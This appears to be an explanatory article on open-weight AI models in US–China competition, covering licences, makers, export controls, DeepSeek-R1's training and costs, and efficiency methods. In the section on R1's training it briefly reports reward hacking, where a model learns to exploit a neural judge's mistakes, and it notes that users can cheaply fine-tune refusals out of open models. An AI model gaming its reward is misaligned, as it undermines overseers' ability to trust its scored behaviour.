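# Open-weight AI models in the competition between the United States and China

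## What are open-weight models, and who makes them in the United States and China?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose files its developer has published, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run it without the developer's involvement. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, Chinese companies have made most of the strongest open-weight models. The leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to their best models but keep the files on their own servers. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what this division means for national security and the AI business.

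### Weights, and what a user can do with them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of numerical dials. During training, an algorithm runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model can predict how a text continues. The model processes and produces text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one.

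The files can be very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and fills 1.56 terabytes. Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the weights to process each token. This reduces calculation, but the computer must still hold the whole model in memory. Muse Spark Open, an American model from October 2026, has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it together. Developers also publish small models, with about a billion weights, that fit on a phone.

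Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They open an app, or their software sends text through an API (application programming interface) to a model on someone else's servers and gets an answer back. Providers usually charge for API use by the token. When Moonshot released K3, it charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, and the company running the model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access.

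Someone who has the weights doesn't need such a service. They can run the model on their own or rented machines and keep their data away from the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance texts in a language that the original training covered poorly. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. Other changes need no new data. A user can store the weights at lower precision to save memory, remove the less useful ones, or merge two models into one. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative. If the licence permits it, the user can share the original or the derivative.

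Distillation, which people often confuse with fine-tuning a downloaded model, means training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require the other model's weights, so developers can distill a closed model through its API. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling closed American models without permission.

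Releasing a model's weights is close to irreversible. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, pointed out that a developer who releases weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate what users do. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, could delete the files, but anyone who already had them could share them by other routes. The French company Mistral first released its Mixtral 8x7B model in 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. However, the NTIA noted that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be legally ordered to take a model down.

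Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, some developers delay it. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab explains that it first offered its newest model through its own service and planned to publish the weights about a week later, once outside testers had finished looking for dangers.

### Open weights, open source and the licence

Politicians and companies often call all of these models "open source", but strictly speaking, an open-source model needs more than public weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person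 to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that cannot lawfully be shared may stay private, but the developer must describe where it came from and how it was selected and processed.

Few well-known models qualify. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported when the definition appeared that Meta's Llama models did not meet it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of the Chinese developers, also describes full openness as uncommon. It counts a model as open if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Organisations can test how an open-weight model behaves but usually cannot find out what went into it. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Scientific American that this is a reason for them to be cautious about adopting one.

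A model's licence determines what users may lawfully do with it. The MIT License and Apache 2.0, both originally used for ordinary software, allow anyone to use, change, sell and redistribute the model. Apache 2.0 also includes a patent grant, which protects users from lawsuits over patented technology in the release. Other licences have special terms for large businesses.

| Licence | Example | Main terms |
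|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 | Any use, including commercial; no patent grant |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3 | Any use, including commercial; patent grant |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | As MIT, but a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | A company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use |
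| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Free for many developers, with "limited commercial terms" |

The revenue threshold in K3's license is easier to reach than it looks, because it counts revenue from any source earned by the licensee and all its affiliates. Every large cloud company that hosts models therefore falls under the clause, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A firm that only builds K3 into its own product is not covered, unless it also sells access to models. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

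Chinese developers have both loosened and tightened their licences. DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, and Alibaba put more restrictive terms on some sizes of its 2024 models. Both companies switched to fully permissive licences in 2025, and Meinhardt and colleagues saw this as a general trend among Chinese developers. K3's terms, a year later, are more restrictive.

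### The makers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish strong models. Five come up most often:

- **DeepSeek** grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which still pays for it. It concentrates on a single flagship model at a time.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen family, which comes in many sizes and covers images and sound as well as text.
- **Moonshot AI**, founded in 2023, makes Kimi. Alibaba and Tencent, another Chinese technology giant, are among its investors.
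- **Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. It began at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has taken money from Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies. The US Commerce Department has placed it on the Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting controlled goods to it without a licence.
- **MiniMax** is a start-up of the same generation as Moonshot, with a model series under its own name.

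Chinese developers of open-weight models have different businesses. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider and can earn money by renting out the computers on which customers run its Qwen models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and use other companies' infrastructure.

Among American companies, Meta did the most to popularise open weights, with Llama in 2023. It released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). OpenAI has published the gpt-oss models and Google the Gemma family, but both companies also keep their most capable lines, GPT and Gemini, closed. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service.

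Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, publishes the Nemotron models and has an interest in more people running models on hardware they buy themselves. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, comes nearest to open source in the strict sense, because it releases the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. Two newcomers released open-weight models in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a service for customising models, published its first in July, a 975-billion-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes as trained from scratch. Amazon (2026) followed on 1 December with Ergo, a model for programming and office work. The models Amazon compared with Ergo give a fair picture of the field at that date. The open ones were Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 from China, Mistral Large 4 from France, and American models from Meta, Nvidia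 and Thinking Machines, while the closed ones all came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training large models, a constraint that American developers do not face. It also restricted exports of the equipment for manufacturing advanced chips, so that Chinese firms could not easily replace the imported chips with domestic ones.

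The US government has revised the rules repeatedly since then. In October 2023 it tightened them to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China under the 2023 rules, but allowed them again within months. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Because the rules have changed so often, any claim about the effect of the export controls needs to include a date.

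A company short of chips cannot serve all the customers it attracts, but if it publishes its model's weights, other firms can serve some of them. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Soon after it published the weights, seven other firms were serving the model on their own machines through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution in Washington, described this to Scientific American as unlocking computing power that other people had paid for. He thought the chip shortage made releasing models more attractive to Chinese laboratories, but that it did not fully explain why they do so.

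### What people disagree about

The security dispute is about the risks an American business takes on when it builds with a Chinese model. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared the spread of these models to that of cheap Huawei network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees consider models the harder case, because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Huawei equipment carries its customers' traffic, whereas a model on a user's own computers need not send anything to its maker. Much of the security argument depends on the technical question of whether the weights themselves can carry a hidden danger.

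The two governments describe the influence of China's open-weight models in opposite terms. President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, and Chinese diplomats present free models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. The House committees see the releases as part of a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Meinhardt and colleagues found that the Chinese state played a substantial but not decisive part. DeepSeek appears to have risen with little or no direct state support.

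A developer that gives away its weights lets other hosts collect revenue it might have earned itself. According to Interconnected, a technology newsletter, this problem lies behind Moonshot's new licence. American companies have the reverse problem of selling what a competitor gives away. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models, warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". Chan thinks it would be a mistake for the leading American laboratories to give up on open weights. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, suggests that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to the cheaper, open alternative.

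Safety concerns apply to American open models as much as to Chinese ones. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The House committees estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In 2024, the NTIA was mainly concerned that open models could help non-experts seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that they could be used to automate cyberattacks. It proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the danger they add beyond what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already make possible, but conceded that there was little evidence for measuring it. The committees report that in September 2026 an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which its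 American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

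## What did DeepSeek-R1 show in January 2025, and how sound was the reaction?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. R1 was about as good at mathematics as the best model OpenAI then sold, and press reports linked it to a training cost of about $6 million. R1's technical results have held up well. The cost figure was plausible, but it was for one training run of an earlier model, and investors were wrong to conclude from it that the industry would need fewer chips.

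### From V3 to the sell-off

R1 is built on V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek published in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, a figure that had been public for a month before the markets reacted to it.

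R1 added training in reasoning, so the model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1-preview, but its o1 models showed users only the final answer, while R1 also showed the working. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published days after the sell-off, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected that showing the working was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", released the weights under the MIT License, and invited developers to train other models on its outputs. It also offered R1 in a free app, which by 27 January had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

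Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. The previous record for a one-day loss in market value was about $279 billion, set by Nvidia the previous September, according to The Edge Singapore. American shares as a whole lost about $1 trillion. Investors feared that if a strong model cost so little to train, technology companies had been overspending on data centres. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) quotes a statement from Nvidia that called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and an example of test-time scaling. Test-time scaling gets better answers by using more computation on each one, so on that view R1 was a reason to buy more chips.

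The same day, President Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Hill's *Trump* reports that he also thought it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might no longer have to spend billions. Days earlier he had announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme, and Meyer (2025) thought R1 had blindsided the administration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 an "impressive model".

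### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the release, describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, as an experiment in pure reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions before this stage. DeepSeek skipped that step because it thought human examples might limit what the model could discover. It started from V3-Base, a version of V3 without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

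This works only for problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. In programming, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that during long training a model learns to exploit that network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

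The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper by the company. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer, a measure of how well it scored compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. To keep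 training stable, the algorithm also limits how strongly one update can favour or suppress an answer, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

The more established algorithm, PPO, estimates the advantage with a separate value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO saves memory by not using a value model. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning, so the benefit of GRPO was mostly that it used fewer resources. Within a year, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on training language models to play Go, described GRPO as "widely used".

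DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students. Over 10,400 training steps, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning grew longer, and it checked and corrected itself more often. The word "wait" rarely appeared early in training but became frequent after step 8,000.

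DeepSeek describes these habits as having developed without anyone teaching them, but details in the paper qualify this. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and it attributes a jump in accuracy and length to that change. V3-Base's training data also contained a great deal of worked mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies adding those answers deliberately. To rule out the influence of OpenAI's reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small Alibaba mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1-preview. After reinforcement learning, this model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. The method therefore did not depend on copying o1, although the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

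R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In that round, DeepSeek used neural networks as judges, but only for the final 400 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

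| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 75% | 80% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek reported these figures and took most of the o1 scores from OpenAI's published results, because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. The 2025 AIME is the better of the two mathematics tests because its problems appeared after R1's training, so R1 can't have memorised them. "On par with o1" was a fair description of R1 in mathematics and contest programming, but R1 answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

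To distill R1 into its six smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, it solved only 47.0%. Training a small model on a stronger model's answers therefore worked better than reinforcement learning and took less computation. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, although it did much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science. People could now run a competent reasoning model on a single good graphics card, and those with more hardware had instructions for making one.

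### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 made for China under the 2022 export rules. Of these, 2.664 million went on pretraining, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek calculated a total cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

A rough calculation shows that the reported hours are plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every weight in use. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. This is about a third of the H800's rated maximum of 990 trillion at 16-bit precision, a level that large training runs commonly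 reach. The maximum is twice as high at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. If DeepSeek had left out most of its hours, the calculated speed would have been implausibly high.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result using general formulas, predicting 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. The dollar figure is therefore less certain than the number of GPU-hours.

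Neither calculation can confirm how many tokens DeepSeek trained on. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not its token count. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, training would have cost about twice as much. He still accepted the cost figure and objected only to what people compared it with.

The technical report states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and hardware purchases. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

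The $6 million also excluded the cost of training R1. DeepSeek first disclosed that cost in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. CTV News notes that the January version had no such figure, so investors who sold on 27 January were reacting to R1's abilities and V3's training cost. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's cost. This again excludes preliminary work, such as tests on a smaller model and two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned.

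Many people compared the $6 million with American companies' total AI spending, which runs to billions, or with Altman's remark in 2023 that training OpenAI's models had cost "much more" than $100 million. A fairer comparison is with single training runs. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest American open-weight model of 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama 3.1's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. Most of the gap in GPU-hours comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, since Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, about eleven times as many as V3 uses.

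### Did the cost fit the trend?

Amodei argued that V3's training cost fit the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models of a year earlier, by a factor he put at two, so a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been normal. He called V3 "on-trend at best" and said the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to reach such a cost.

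This conclusion depends heavily on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020, Amodei's former team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, though he believed progress had since sped up, and the estimate ignored improvements in hardware. With 1.68 in place of 4, the expected saving would be a little over threefold. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is a larger saving than the slower trend would give but a smaller one than the faster trend would. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

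Later models support his main point that low training costs were not unique to DeepSeek. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, which is fewer hours than V3 needed. For MiniMax's M1, another Chinese reasoning model, it puts the reinforcement-learning stage at $530,000, the same order of magnitude as R1's. Both companies could already read DeepSeek's papers by then, so these figures can't show whether they would have become as efficient without those papers.

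The prediction behind the sell-off, that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, was wrong. Amodei had called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because AI companies had always used efficiency gains to train better models. They continued to do so. Nvidia had regained the lost value by the summer of 2025, and by 2026 American companies were building so many data centres that they financed the construction mainly with bonds.

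### What R1 said about chip controls

R1 appeared a little over two years after the United States first restricted chip exports to China, and both supporters and opponents of that policy cited it as evidence. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the sell-off, argues that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes the weaker claim that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building near-frontier models.

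Amodei, who had called for stronger controls a few weeks before, replied that DeepSeek's success did not mean the controls had failed. H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek had probably bought them before the ban. He took the company's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s, the best of that generation. He thought the controls might stop China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful models of 2026 and 2027 to require, though he did not believe Washington had designed them to keep out a few tens of thousands.

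The evidence favours Amodei's account of when DeepSeek got its chips. The Decoder reports that Nvidia later confirmed the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect. R1 is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do under the stricter rules of October 2023. The argument that scarcity helped DeepSeek is also hard to reconcile with what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, which was that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

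The weaker claim has held up better. Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models, and many more of them do so now than in January 2025. Amodei expected the opposite, writing that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new and cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose.

His larger prediction, that controls would hold China back once training required millions of chips, has not been properly tested, because Washington had loosened the controls again by the end of 2025. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity for Kimi K3's subscribers in July 2026, after it had already trained the model. This suggests that the controls have so far limited how many people Chinese companies can serve more than their ability to train strong models, although a sudden rush of customers can also overwhelm a company with unrestricted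 access to chips.

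## Which efficiency methods did Chinese laboratories publish, and who adopted them?

DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed accounts of how they make large models cheaper to train and run. Most of their methods extend ideas from American laboratories. The best-documented adopters are other Chinese companies, but some Western developers use the methods too. The leading American laboratories keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have borrowed.

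All the models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (61 in V3). Each layer has an attention mechanism, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of a large model's weights.

### Small experts and a shared one

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 per token, which allows 28 possible pairs. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 much smaller experts and uses 8, which allows about 410 trillion combinations. DeepSeek uses such small experts so that each can specialise more narrowly. V3 also sends every token through one shared expert, so that the others don't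 each have to learn common patterns.

For each token, the router scores how well each expert suits it, from 0 to 1, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and then adds the shared expert's output.

During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips. If the router keeps picking the same few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a small number added to its score when the router chooses. After every training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by the same amount for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and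 the original scores still determine how much each one contributes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this worked better than penalties alone, although DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

DeepSeek staff calculated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. Unlike V3, both of those models use all their weights for every token. The paper describes the saving as an order of magnitude, which is true of the comparison with Llama, but V3 needs only 37% fewer operations than the Alibaba model.

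Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes separate tests of this principle. In small experiments, Moonshot kept the number of active weights constant and varied the total number of experts. With 48 total experts per active expert, training needed 41% less computation to reach the same accuracy than with 8 per active expert, and 13% less than with 32, the ratio in DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot therefore gave K2 384 experts, of which it uses 8. These experiments support DeepSeek's approach but also suggest that each further increase saves less. Kimi K3 has a slightly higher ratio, with 896 experts and 16 in use.

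### Latent attention

When a model generates a token, its attention mechanism compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key. It then combines the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. Many units called heads do this in parallel. Keys and values don't change once the model has calculated them, so the server stores them in a cache. With long texts, the cache fills the chips' memory, and reading it slows the model down.

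DeepSeek first used multi-head latent attention in V2, in May 2024. The method stores one short list of numbers per token, and the model can compute the keys and values for every head from that list. The model learns this compression during training. In V3, the list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position.

V3 has 128 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention of this size would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, while latent attention stores 576. For a text of 131,072 tokens, about the longest V3 accepts, with 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up:

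- ordinary attention: 32,768 × 61 × 2 × 131,072 ≈ 524 GB
- latent attention: 576 × 61 × 2 × 131,072 ≈ 9 GB

An H800 chip has 80 GB of memory, so with ordinary attention the cache for a single user's text could fill more than six of them. The 57-fold saving over ordinary attention exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, though, because its competitors had already switched to grouped-query attention, a Google method in which several heads share the same keys and values. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 70 KB per token for V3, 328 KB for the Alibaba model and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes V3's about 5 to 7 times smaller than the other two.

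Anyone can check these memory figures from the models' published dimensions, but DeepSeek's claim that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention is harder to check because it rests on the company's own tests. Moonshot used latent attention in K2, a trillion-weight model, which at least shows that another company could build a strong model with it. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads to 64, after finding that doubling them reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the computation needed for a 128,000-token text by 83%.

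### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers halves the memory they take up and, in theory, doubles the speed at which a chip can calculate, but 8 bits can represent at most 256 values. The software therefore scales the numbers so that the largest fits the top of the available range. If one scale covers a whole matrix, a single unusually large number pushes the others towards zero, where they lose most of their precision. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and every 128 × 128 block of weights, so an outlier affects only the numbers that share its scale.

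The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. It also kept attention, the router and a master copy of the weights at higher precision.

To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, in 8-bit and 16-bit versions. The larger was similar in size to V2, which has 236 billion weights. The prediction errors of each model's two versions stayed within 0.25% of each other, which is within normal random variation. The time saved on V3 is less clear. V3's training ran at about a third of the H800's 16-bit limit, a speed that 16-bit training often reaches too, so much of the theoretical gain was probably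 lost elsewhere, for instance in moving data between chips.

Others have since trained models successfully with small blocks of 8-bit numbers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a study of training algorithms, repeated some of its experiments in MXFP8, a format that also gives each small group of numbers its own scale. This is poor evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because American companies had helped define such formats in 2023 and Nvidia had announced support for them in its next chips before V3 appeared. DeepSeek showed that the approach could work in a very large model, on a chip that did not support it directly.

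### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes the cache smaller, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation these comparisons take. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in V3.2 to skip most of them. It developed the method further in V4, which accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first kind merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. A small component called the lightning indexer then quickly scores each merged entry for relevance to the current token. Full attention uses only the highest-scoring entries, plus unmerged entries for the most recent tokens. The second kind of layer merges far more tokens into each entry and then uses all the entries.

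DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. V3.2 already had sparse attention, so these figures show only the benefit of V4's changes, not that of sparse attention as a whole. Part of the reduction in cache comes from storing most of it in 8 bits, which nearly halves its size. The main danger of sparse attention is that the indexer could overlook an important passage. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-text benchmarks, which suggests this is not a serious problem, but independent tests would be more convincing.

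Moonshot uses a different method for long texts, called Kimi Delta Attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the text. Moonshot's K3 model combines it with a version of latent attention, a method DeepSeek replaced in V4.

### Muon at scale

An optimiser is the algorithm that calculates how to change a model's weights at each training step. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and other researchers published in 2024, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. A proposed change to a matrix combines many independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weaker directions.

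Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a simple formula several times. V4's version ends with two rounds of

s → 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

where s is a singular value. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two. Eight earlier rounds with different coefficients bring the values close to 1 more quickly.

Moonshot adapted Muon for large language models and first used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot made two changes. It added weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero so that they don't grow too large, and it adjusted the size of the updates for different matrices. Moonshot reports that Muon did substantially better than AdamW with the same computation and data.

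In a larger test model with 53 billion weights, the scores from comparing queries with keys rose above 1,000, high enough to disrupt training. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each head after every step. If that score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the head's queries and keys. If the score is 400, for example, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. With QK-Clip added to Muon, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jump in prediction error. This shows that Muon can be stable at that scale, but not that it saved computation there. DeepSeek's training of V3 with AdamW had also been stable.

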